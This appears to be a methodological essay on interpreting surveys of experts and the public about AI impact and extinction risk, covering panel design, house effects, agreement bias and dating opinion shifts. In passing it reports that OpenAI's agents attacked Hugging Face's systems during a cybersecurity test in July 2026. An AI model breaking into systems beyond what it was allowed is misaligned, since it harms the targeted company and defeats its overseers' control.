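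A later question about artificial general intelligence (AGI) avoided the main ambiguity by asking for a probability. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. That is still a forecast of what the panel will say.

### What following the same people adds

By spring 2026 the panel had repeated one question from its first wave, about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who completed both waves, about nine months apart. The answer scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

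| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The changes among the experts and superforecasters can't come from newcomers, because the same 264 people answered both times. About 15% of them raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. A repeated cross-section would have shown only the small net rise, not these individual changes in both directions.

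A panel also measures change more precisely. Suppose n people answer in each wave, their answers have a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between a person's two answers is ρ. The margin of error on the change in the mean is

- 1.96 × σ × √(2/n) for two separate samples
- 1.96 × σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n) for a panel

If the correlation ρ between people's answers in the two surveys is 0.75, the panel's margin of error is half that of separate samples of the same size, which would need four times as many people to match it. At least 204 of the 264 panelists were experts, since the panel had only 60 superforecasters. If individual changes typically differ from the average change by about one level, the experts' margin of error is about 0.14, so their rise of 0.20 is probably more than chance.

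The rise is less certain for the whole panel. If the 204 are all the matched experts, they make up 60% of the original 339. The other 40% would have had to lower their forecasts by 0.3 on average to cancel the rise. The organisers could check for signs of this by comparing the first answers of experts who returned with those of experts who didn't.

Months of taking part in a panel may change experts' views. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations of their forecasts. Asking the same questions of a fresh sample of similar experts would show how large this effect is.

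The repeated question is also about the size of AI's impact, not its risk. An expert can expect AI to matter as much as agriculture did and welcome it, and 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. LEAP has therefore shown that individual experts came to expect a larger impact from AI, but not yet that any of them became more worried. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), an earlier study that recontacted machine-learning researchers, also concerned forecasts of the technology, and found that expectations about human-level or high-level machine intelligence had stayed stable.

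Reader surveys and leaders' polls could gain some of the same advantage with little extra effort. If the summit's organisers asked each guest to enter a private code, they could match the answers of people who returned the following year. They could then report how much those guests had changed their minds, separately from the effect of inviting new people.

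## Reading public opinion polls on AI risk over time

Polls of the general public avoid one problem of the community surveys, because pollsters can use census data to weight their samples to match the population. But few pollsters ask the same question twice, and Our World in Data calls long-run, comparable opinion data on AI rare.

### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Four pollsters have each asked Americans a broad question about AI more than once. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers six waves of a question on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers a survey, run with Bentley University, on whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Quinnipiac University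 asks about AI's harm and good in people's day-to-day lives. Only YouGov asks about extinction, with a question on how concerned people are, if at all, about the possibility that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth".

The table shows the percentage giving the more worried answer. A dash means that the sources give no figure for that year.

| Pollster and answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
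|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Gallup: more harm than good | – | – | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |
| Quinnipiac: more harm than good in daily life | – | – | – | – | 44 | 55, then 53 |
| YouGov: very or somewhat concerned about the end of the human race | – | – | 46, then 43 | 36 | 37, then 43 | 45 |

Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports Quinnipiac's figure for March 2026 as 55%, an "11% increase" since April 2025. This presumably means 11 percentage points, so the 44% for April 2025 is calculated by subtracting 11 from 55.

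YouGov's series begins with *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which had 20,810 respondents in April 2023. YouGov asked 1,989 people that November, and about 1,100 in each later poll for which the sources give a number. MarketingProfs relays the result for late 2024, YouGov (2025) gives those for March and June 2025, and YouGov (2026) asked again between 31 March and 2 April 2026.

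Whether concern about extinction has risen depends on where the series starts. It rose by 9 points between late 2024 and April 2026, which is more than the margin of error of about 5.5 points for a difference between two polls of that size. But it was still 1 point lower in April 2026 than in April 2023. Concern had fallen and then recovered, and a chart that starts in 2024 shows only the recovery.

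In Pew's series, nearly all of the rise in the "more concerned" share came between 2022 and 2023. The total has been flat since then, but between 2023 and 2026 the share rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

The Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which began in 2021, also asks American adults the same questions over time. It is mainly about whether AI systems could have feelings and how people should treat them if they do, so most of its trends don't measure fear of AI.

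### Random samples and volunteers

Pew and Gallup use probability samples. They recruit panel members by drawing addresses or phone numbers at random, which gives nearly every adult a known chance of an invitation. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, which people sign up for themselves. It picks respondents from the panel to resemble the country, then gives more weight to people from groups that are still underrepresented. For the April 2026 poll, YouGov weighted by gender, age, race, education, region and past votes, among other things, and took its demographic targets from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey.

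Weighting makes a poll less precise, because a few people end up counting for a lot. In April 2026 the heaviest respondent had a weight of 5.017 and the lightest 0.051, so one person's answer counted nearly a hundred times as much as another's. When the weights average 1 and have a standard deviation of s, the effective sample size is roughly

n / (1 + s²) = 1,099 / (1 + 0.809²) ≈ 664

and the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/664), or 3.8 points, which is the figure YouGov gives. Without the weights it would have been 3.0.

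The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) reported a similar margin of error, 3.5 points, for a probability-based survey of 1,330 adults on AI. Annenberg's margin reflects the chance variation in drawing a random sample, while YouGov's holds only if its volunteers, after weighting, answer as a random sample would.

People who join online panels may use AI more than others of their age and education, which could make polls understate concern about AI. In June 2025, 27% of YouGov's weekly AI users expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 47% of all respondents. Weekly users made up 32% of the sample, so about 56% of the other respondents must have expected a negative effect. If the true share of weekly users was only 25%, the national figure should have been 49%, and the poll understated concern by 2 points, which hardly matters.

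### House effects

A house effect is a consistent difference between the results of pollsters who ask about the same thing. It can come from how they recruit people, whether they use interviewers, how they weight the answers and how they handle people who have no opinion. A columnist who compared Gallup's 40% from 2023 with Pew's 52% from 2026 could report that the share of Americans who are negative about AI had grown by 12 points in three years. But the share went from 40% to 39% in Gallup's series and was 52% both times in Pew's. Comparing Pew's 2023 figure with Gallup's 2026 figure would show a fall of 13 points.

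Part of the gap between Pew's and Gallup's results comes from their different questions, since a person can feel mostly concerned about AI and still think it does as much good as harm. But whatever its cause, the gap can stay steady over time, as it nearly does among adults under 30.

| Adults aged 18 to 29 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
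| Gallup: more harm than good | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| Gap in points | 12 | 12 | 11 | 8 |

Gallup and Pew report different levels for young adults every year, but both series fall by 3 points in 2024 and then rise steeply. Because the two pollsters used separate panels and different questions and still found almost the same movement, it is very likely that young adults did turn against AI. For adults of all ages, the gap between the two pollsters varies more, from 12 points in 2023 to 19 in 2025 and 13 in 2026, so adding 12 points to a Gallup figure won't reliably give the Pew figure.

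Polls with similar wording can produce different results. Gallup and Quinnipiac both ask about "more harm than good", but in 2026 Gallup found 39% and Quinnipiac 53–55%. The main reason is probably that Gallup offers the option of equal harm and good, which 52% chose. Among people who took a side, 81% in Gallup's survey said more harm, compared with 61% in Quinnipiac's September poll, which makes Gallup's respondents look more pessimistic. Quinnipiac also asks about people's own lives, which tends to draw milder answers. In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 46% expected AI to have negative effects on society and 28% expected negative effects on themselves.

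Counting or excluding undecided people can also change how polls compare. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found in March that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities and 5% gave no opinion. A few days later, YouGov found that 64% expected fewer jobs and 18% were "not sure". Excluding the undecided raises these figures to 74% and 78%, making YouGov's the higher one.

### General unease and fear of extinction

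Far more Americans are concerned about everyday harms from AI than about extinction. In April 2026, 81% were very or somewhat concerned about misleading deepfakes, 81% about the loss of privacy and 76% about AI replacing jobs, compared with 45% about the end of the human race. 80% were concerned about "a decline of human oversight in decision-making", a mild form of losing control, so results on loss of control can't be used to measure concern about extinction. AI researchers also rank false information above catastrophes.

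These worries haven't risen and fallen together. Between April 2023 and late 2024, concern about extinction fell by 10 points in YouGov's polls. Pew's measure of general concern was 52% in 2023 and 51% a year later. Among American workers, concern about losing their own job or hours to AI stayed between 34% and 36% in YouGov's polls from July 2023 to April 2026, while concern about extinction fell and then recovered.

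Expectations of job losses can fall while concern about extinction rises. In August 2024, 48% of workers told YouGov that AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry, but by June 2025 only 31% did. Over roughly the same months, concern about extinction rose from 36% to 43%. By April 2026, the share of workers expecting fewer jobs in their industry had risen back to 41%.

Much of the recent rise in unease about AI is about jobs. The share of Americans expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 in Pew's surveys, from 73% to 79% in a year in Gallup's, and from 56% to 70% in 11 months in Quinnipiac's. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. YouGov's series is an exception, since the 63% who expected fewer jobs in February 2026 were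 not significantly different from the share in September 2025 (YouGov, 2026). Pew's overall measure of concern also rose by only 1 point between 2024 and 2026, so a clear rise in fear for jobs may not appear in answers to a general question, and is even less likely to appear in answers to one about extinction.

Between March and June 2025, concern about extinction rose by 6 points, the share of people very concerned about deepfakes by 5, and the share expecting AI to harm society by 7. These answers may have risen together because people became more negative about AI in general, or because the June sample happened to include more pessimistic people.

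### Questions that invite agreement

Agreement bias is the tendency to say "yes" or "likely" to whatever statement a pollster puts forward. In an October 2025 poll for Yahoo News, YouGov asked 1,770 adults how likely various futures were. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. Android Central (2025) reports that 61% in the same poll thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence".

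A pair of exactly opposite statements would reveal how many people agree with anything. Suppose a fraction y of respondents call every statement likely, and a fraction p of the rest sincerely believe the first one. Then

- the statement gets y + (1 − y)p
- its opposite gets y + (1 − y)(1 − p)

and the two add up to 1 + y, so the excess over 100% is the share who always agree. In the Yahoo poll, the statements about control and about intelligence add up to 124%, which means that at least 24% of respondents called both likely. This isn't proof of agreement bias, because an AI could escape control without being smarter than people. But the two statements sit oddly together.

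It's also odd that more people called the destruction of humanity likely (53%) than were concerned about it in YouGov's own polls before and after (43% and 45%). In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), only 27% thought that AI was likely to make humanity extinct. The gap between the two "likely" results more probably comes from differences in wording, answer options and sample than from fear halving in eight months.

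Polls by advocacy groups need the same scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reports that half of Americans consider serious harm to humanity very likely if companies build advanced AI "without proper safeguards". YouGov asks a neutral question about AI's effects on society, with equal numbers of positive and negative answers, and 24% chose "very negative" in April 2026. The institute's result depends heavily on its condition, because someone who trusts companies to build good safeguards can think harm is very likely without them and still expect AI to turn out well. Since the two questions differ in both this condition and their answer format, comparing the results can't show how much agreement bias contributed.

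The AI Policy Institute, which also campaigns for government action on AI, found that 83% of Americans favour "regulating or slowing" AI, according to NDTV. That figure combines two policies, and polls that asked about them separately found different levels of support. In April 2026, 75% told YouGov they wanted more regulation. In September, 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that slowing AI down would be a good thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

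### What came before the question

Question order, which may have affected the researchers' answers, also changed in YouGov's series. YouGov asked about the end of the human race as the third of three questions in April 2023. In April 2026 it was the last of 30 published questions, after questions on deepfakes, harmful weapons, conscious machines and the military use of deadly force. Those earlier questions could have pushed the answers up or down. The results were almost equal, at 46% and 45%, but an order effect could have offset a real shift in opinion.

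Naming AI in the question may also affect how much concern people report. In a separate survey, YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so this share should be at least as high as the share concerned about AI, which was 45% in April 2026. The 4-point difference could be chance, or people may find a named cause easier to imagine, as may have happened with the researchers' extinction questions.

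### When AI must compete with other problems

A question that names AI can't measure salience, meaning whether the issue comes to mind unprompted. Every month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list, and the nearest category to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology". In Gallup (2026), which covers 1–19 July, fewer than 0.5% of people gave an answer in that category. Gallup shows 1% in its two latest readings, probably those for August and September, compared with 30% for the government and poor leadership in the latest one. Because the figures are rounded, a rise from 0.4% to 0.6%, or two people in a poll of 1,000, would be enough to produce this change. The category will also miss some concern about AI, because a person who fears losing work to AI may answer "jobs".

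The poll that Jain reported measured both kinds of concern in the same people. In it, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6% put AI among their two most important issues, but only about 2% did both. So about two-thirds of the voters who made AI a top issue didn't think extinction was likely, and must have had other reasons. Jain concludes in the title that voters "don't care", which goes too far, because a voter with only two choices may pick prices and healthcare and still rank AI third.

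### Polls after the summer of 2026

Pollsters asked many new questions after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026 and AI researchers gave public warnings in September. Pew's latest wave was in June, before both events. Few results from the later polls can be compared with earlier ones.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares survey results from September 2026 with results from 2023. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes one repeated question and a new one about human survival. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the dates and sample size (2,064 adults) of a POLITICO poll. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll, and LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday'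 warnings* reports on a British poll by Opinium.

| Poll | Dates | Result | Earlier reading in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | September | Concerned about AI ending humanity: liberals 61%, conservatives 44% | 42% and 45% in 2023 |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September | AI has a negative impact on society: 39% | 36% in August |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | More harm than good in daily life: 53% | 55% in March |
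| Quinnipiac | Same poll | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival: 73% | None |
| POLITICO | 13–15 September | At least a moderate risk of extinction: 63% | None |
| AP-NORC | Published 8 October | AI is developing too fast: 64% | None |
| Opinium (Britain) | September | Pause the most powerful AI: 37%; stop it: 18% | None |

Answers to the repeated questions changed much less than the headlines suggest. Quinnipiac's figure fell by 2 points. The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose by 3 points, but with 1,277 respondents and a similar number in August, the margin of error on that change would be at least 3.9 points.

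YouGov found the clearest rise among liberals, at 19 points. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, that rise alone would add roughly 5 points to the national figure. But the comparison is with 2023, so the rise could have happened at any time in those three years, and the group of people who call themselves liberal may also have changed.

The most dramatic numbers come from new questions. The gap between Quinnipiac's 73% and YouGov's 45% from April can't be read as a 28-point rise in concern, because Quinnipiac asked whether future AI could "potentially threaten" human survival, a much weaker claim than that AI will end the human race. POLITICO's 63% includes the 26% who saw a "moderate" risk, and a respondent might use that word for a 5% chance. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* reports little difference between the parties in this poll, but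 the breakdown in The Blaze adds up to 72% on the left and 61% on the right.

The new polls do show greater concern about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same ranking in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults conducted on 16–18 September.

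A poll's publication date can also make it look like a reaction to recent events. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (October 2026) reported that AI had entered the top ten of Chapman University's annual survey of American fears for the first time, with its effect on politics in third place. Chapman had collected the answers in the spring. According to *Czego boją się Amerykanie bardziej niż AI?*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, this was also the first year the survey asked about AI, so AI could not have made the list before. Chapman expects to keep the questions, and the next edition will be the first that can show a change.

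## Dating a shift and linking it to an event

If support for a policy is 40% in one January and 50% in the next, it may have jumped during a single week in June or risen gradually all year. Two waves of a survey show only that the change happened sometime between their fieldwork dates, the weeks in which people answered. This rules out events outside that window but leaves every event inside it as a possible explanation.

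The timeline below shows the main survey waves and the events that people most often credit with changing opinion, including two open letters from 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In May, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which ranked the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

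| Date | People answering | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Researcher survey | |
| 16 September to 13 October 2019 | Zhang and colleagues' survey | |
| Early 2020 | | COVID-19 spreads worldwide |
| Before July 2021 | EA Survey, 2020 wave | |
| 24 February 2022 | | Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine |
| 12 June to 3 August 2022 | Researcher survey | |
| November to December 2022 | EA Survey | FTX collapses (November); ChatGPT launches (30 November) |
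| 14 March 2023 | | GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | | Letter calling for a pause |
| 30 May 2023 | | Statement on extinction risk |
| 5 to 24 October 2023 | Researcher survey | |
| December 2024 | Researcher survey; EA Survey begins | |
| July 2026 | | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| September 2026 | Several public polls | Researchers and company heads call for a slowdown |

The 2022 EA Survey was still open when ChatGPT launched, so the organisers could compare ratings of AI from people who answered before and after the launch. In the 2020 wave, early and late respondents were about equally likely to give a longtermist cause their highest rating, so a clear jump in December 2022 would be fairly good evidence that the launch had an effect. But FTX had collapsed only weeks earlier, and reactions to the collapse could have been changing in the same month.

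### Researchers' priorities moved before ChatGPT

The share of researchers wanting more AI safety research rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and summer 2022. The last of the 2022 respondents answered almost four months before ChatGPT launched, so neither ChatGPT nor later events can explain that rise. Between the 2022 survey and the next one, when ChatGPT, GPT-4 and both letters were released, the share rose by 2 points.

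The first rise was larger than the second even after allowing for sampling error. The first could have been as small as 10 points and the second as large as 8.

The 27% of respondents who didn't finish the 2022 survey are a more serious problem. If none of them answered this question, and only 49% of them would have wanted more safety research, the same as in 2016, the true figure for 2022 would be 0.73 × 68 + 0.27 × 49, or about 63%. The rise before ChatGPT would shrink to 14 points and the rise after it would grow to 7, so two-thirds of the change would still have come before the launch.

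The survey results don't rule out an effect of ChatGPT on support for safety research. Support had previously risen by an average of about 3 points a year, a pace that would have added 4 points between the 2022 and 2023 waves. The observed increase of 2 points is too imprecise to show whether the rise continued at that pace or stopped.

In the EA Survey, too, much of the change came early. AI's rating had roughly caught up with that of global poverty by the 2022 wave, at most a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Elsey and Moss describe a steady increase in AI's rating from 2019.

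### How far the 2019 survey narrows the date

A window from 2016 to 2022 is too wide to be of much use. Zhang and colleagues' *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey from autumn 2019 with a similar item, which used the same five steps from "much less" to "much more". In that survey, 68% wanted AI safety to have a higher priority. If this item were equivalent to the one in the researcher survey, the whole rise would have happened within about three years.

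Zhang and colleagues asked how much "AI safety" should be prioritised, whereas the question in the researcher survey is about "AI safety research", and they used a broader definition of safety. They had rewritten the 2016 definition after consulting people who work on AI safety, and they warn that the new version may account for the apparent growth since 2016.

A fairly small wording effect would undermine the narrower date. If support had risen in a straight line from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, it would have been 59% or 60% in autumn 2019. So if the new wording added 8 or 9 points, the 2019 result would fit a steady rise from 2016 to 2022. The organisers of the researcher survey could measure the effect by giving each wording to a random half of a future wave. Until someone does this, the shift can safely be dated only to between 2016 and August 2022.

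The narrower date would rule out some candidate causes. The NeurIPS conference began to require statements about the impact of research in 2020, so that requirement couldn't have contributed to a rise that was complete by autumn 2019. Two earlier events would remain candidates. In 2018, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's work for the US military, and in 2019 OpenAI released its GPT-2 text generator in stages, citing possible misuse.

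The 2019 survey could also help to show whether support rose because people changed their minds or because newcomers were more supportive. The people invited included some who had published at the two conferences in 2015 and taken the 2016 survey, and others who had published there in 2018. Both groups got the 2019 wording, so higher support in the 2018 group would suggest that newcomers had raised the overall figure.

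### Several events in one window

The forecast date of HLMI, by contrast, moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier between summer 2022 and October 2023. ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause of the larger shift, but Grace and colleagues also list the two letters and the first moves towards regulation among the events of that year. One of those moves, the AI Safety Summit in Britain, took place on 1–2 November 2023, after the survey had closed, so only its announcement could have influenced the answers.

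One way to choose between candidate events is to compare the answers each should have changed. An impressive product should make advanced AI seem closer, while letters about danger should raise estimates of risk or support for safety research. The Center for AI Safety also said its statement aimed to make severe concerns easier to voice, so reported risk could have risen even if private opinion stayed the same. The HLMI date moved much earlier, support for safety research barely changed, and the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell. These results fit ChatGPT and GPT-4 better than the letters, although changes in who answered could have hidden an increase in concern.

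The forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 identical questions about tasks such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. The forecast dates were earlier in 2023 for 21 of them and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. Most of these dates were already close, so they had less room to move than HLMI. But the 11 later dates suggest that the 2023 respondents weren't simply people who expected everything sooner.

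ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released 15 weeks apart, and a survey wave in early 2023 could have separated their effects. GPT-4 and the pause letter came only eight days apart, too close together for any survey of this kind to separate theirs. Forecasting websites such as Metaculus, where people can update their predictions on any day, can date a shift more precisely, but they show when their volunteers changed their minds, and AI researchers may have changed theirs at a different time.

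### Explaining the EA Survey's 2020 peak

The organisers of the EA Survey suggest several reasons why ratings of most causes peaked in the 2020 wave: COVID-19, the war in Ukraine, a peak in the movement's funds and the state of the global economy. The dates rule out the war, because Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022 and the results of the 2020 wave were out by July 2021. Fighting in eastern Ukraine had gone on since 2014, but that doesn't explain why ratings rose between 2018 and 2020.

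The organisers may have had a later rise in mind. In their account of the 2022 wave, Elsey and Moss linked the war and the pandemic to large increases for nuclear security and biosecurity between 2020 and 2022. That makes sense for nuclear security, because the invasion happened between those two waves. The organisers probably reused this explanation in their analysis of the 2024 wave and applied it to the wrong year, though they don't say so.

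| Explanation | Could it affect the 2020 wave? | Causes it should raise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Yes | Biosecurity, perhaps mental health | Mental health rose by 2020; biosecurity's large rise came from 2020 to 2022 |
| War in Ukraine | No | Nuclear security | Large rise from 2020 to 2022 |
| More money in the movement | Yes | All causes | Most rose by 2020, but global poverty fell |

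COVID-19 coincided with the peak but doesn't explain its breadth well, because a pandemic gives no obvious reason to rate nuclear security or research into cause prioritisation more highly. Biosecurity, the cause closest to a pandemic, had its large increase after 2020, which is also odd if COVID-19 caused the peak. People may have needed time to decide that preventing future pandemics deserved more of the movement's money.

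The changes to the answer options between 2019 and 2020 fit the timing of the shift in ratings at least as well as changes in funding or the global economy do. More money could have raised many ratings at once, and the organisers say that FTX and related events reduced funds from 2021 onwards. But FTX did not collapse until November 2022, so if money had driven the ratings, they should have stayed high until then. The global economy is an even weaker explanation for a high point, since much of the world was in recession in 2020.

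The peak may also be misdated. There was no wave in 2021, so if ratings are higher in 2020 than in 2019 and 2022, opinion could have actually peaked at any point between the 2019 and 2022 waves.

### Using other causes as a comparison

When most causes rise together, an analyst can subtract the general movement from the change in AI's rating:

AI-specific change = change in AI's average − average change in the other causes

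Here is an invented example, loosely modelled on the period from 2020 to 2022.

| Cause | Change in average rating |
|---|---|
| AI risk | +0.40 |
| Biosecurity | +0.30 |
| Nuclear security | +0.35 |
| Global poverty | −0.05 |
| Mental health | 0.00 |

The other four causes rose by 0.15 on average, and subtracting that from AI's rise leaves 0.25. This assumes that, without any AI-specific influence, AI's rating would have changed as much as the others did on average. That is hard to defend if a pandemic and a war had just raised the ratings of two of them. Comparing AI only with biosecurity and nuclear security leaves a rise of less than 0.08, while using only global poverty and mental health leaves more than 0.42. The analyst needs to choose the comparison causes before seeing the results, and to leave out those affected by a major event of their own.

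The method also assumes that news about AI doesn't change the ratings of other causes. If people lower their rating of global poverty because AI now seems more urgent, the subtraction counts the same change of mind twice. Alarm about AI could instead make people more worried about every existential risk.

Elsey and Moss reason similarly but don't do the subtraction. They don't attribute the increases for nuclear security and biosecurity to the war and the pandemic, because several other causes also rose between 2020 and 2022 and the movement may have been promoting existential risks as a group.

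### Answers from 2024 in the news of 2026

Like Chapman University's survey of fears, the researcher survey can seem to reflect events that happened after people answered it. Grace and colleagues posted a preprint on the October 2023 wave on 5 January 2024, about ten weeks after the last answer. Results from the December 2024 wave took 21 months to come out. In July 2025, AlexChalk asked on a forum for newer surveys of researchers (*AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, 2025), and Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. That October, AI Impacts still listed them as "coming soon".

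The survey results appeared in September 2026, during a public alarm about AI. In July, about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI very soon. Respondents took the survey in December 2024, so they could not have known about any of these events.

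Press reports used the answers in different ways. Portfolio argued that researchers had been worried for years, so the alarm was more than media panic. Old answers are good evidence for that. The article also gives the fieldwork date, but its teaser says in the present tense that half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. SMARTmania gives the date too, but presents the survey as a broader sample alongside interviews with 12 current and former AI company employees, as if both described the same moment.

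NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that surveys of researchers and safety experts "suggest growing concern". The surveys it cites include a late-2025 study of more than 270 experts and a 2024 poll of Americans, each of which surveyed a different group once. The article also says the 2023 extinction statement came a year after ChatGPT's launch, but the gap was six months.

Researchers can make the same mistake. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) compares the answers of 241 AI models with those of the 1,321 researchers who answered the same question in October 2023. The researchers' median was 5%, half the models' 10%. In December 2024 the researchers' median was also 10%, and that result had been public for about two months when the paper came out.

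The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers after the incidents, on 1–9 October 2026, and almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describes the same poll but reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop development. The poll can't be used to extend the researcher survey, in which 34% preferred slower progress in 2024, because it asked a different question and found respondents in a different way. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of more than 9 points.

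The poll found that 9.7% of respondents expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative. That share can't be compared directly with the 9% for an extremely bad outcome in the 2023 researcher survey, which is the average probability that the researchers gave.

### How many waves it takes to see a jump

Telling a jump from a steady trend takes at least three waves, two of them on the same side of the event. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the results at times t₁, t₂ and t₃, and the event falls between the second and third waves, then

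jump = (y₃ − y₂) − (y₂ − y₁) × (t₃ − t₂) / (t₂ − t₁)

The last part is the change that the earlier trend would have produced anyway. Researchers' support for safety research rose 19 points in the roughly 72 months between the earlier waves and 2 points in the roughly 15 months between the later ones, so the jump is 2 − 19 × 15/72, or about −2 points. The margin of error is 7.4 points, larger than for the simple difference between two waves, because the trend is also uncertain. An extra rise of more than about 5 points after summer 2022 is therefore unlikely if support had been rising in a straight line before then, which can't be tested with three waves.

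Four waves, two before the event and two after, also show whether the trend continued at a new pace. The HLMI forecasts come close to this design, with dates of 2061, 2060, 2047 and 2042. In the 14 months after October 2023, the date moved earlier at a rate of about 4.3 years per year. If it had moved at that rate since ChatGPT's launch, the trend would explain nearly 4 of the 13 years between the 2060 and 2047 forecasts, leaving about 9 for a jump. But the four dates would be the same if the forecast had moved earlier rapidly throughout 2023 and then slowed. Six waves, three on each side, would allow some check on whether the trend was straight.

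The waves also need enough respondents. For a share near 70%, with evenly spaced waves and an event halfway between the middle two, the margins of error on the jump are roughly:

| Design | 263 answers per wave | 1,300 answers per wave |
|---|---|---|
| Four waves | 12 points | 6 points |
| Six waves, same pace before and after | 9 points | 4 points |

Waves every six months would be a reasonable compromise, since six of them take two and a half years and the gap between waves is short enough to rule out many other events as the cause of a shift. Asking people immediately before and after an event, as in the survey of the Harvard audience, rules out even more of them but can't show whether the change lasts.

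The researcher survey isn't well placed to measure the effect of the 2026 incidents. If its next wave went out in December 2026, it would cover a two-year gap that included every AI model released since the last wave. The organisers could date shifts more precisely with the same number of invitations by sending them to randomly chosen researchers throughout the year. With 20,000 invitations and a 10% response rate, about 165 people would answer each month. A single month's result would have a margin of error of about 7 points, but the organisers could combine the months before an event and compare them with the combined months after it, even if they hadn't known its date in advance.
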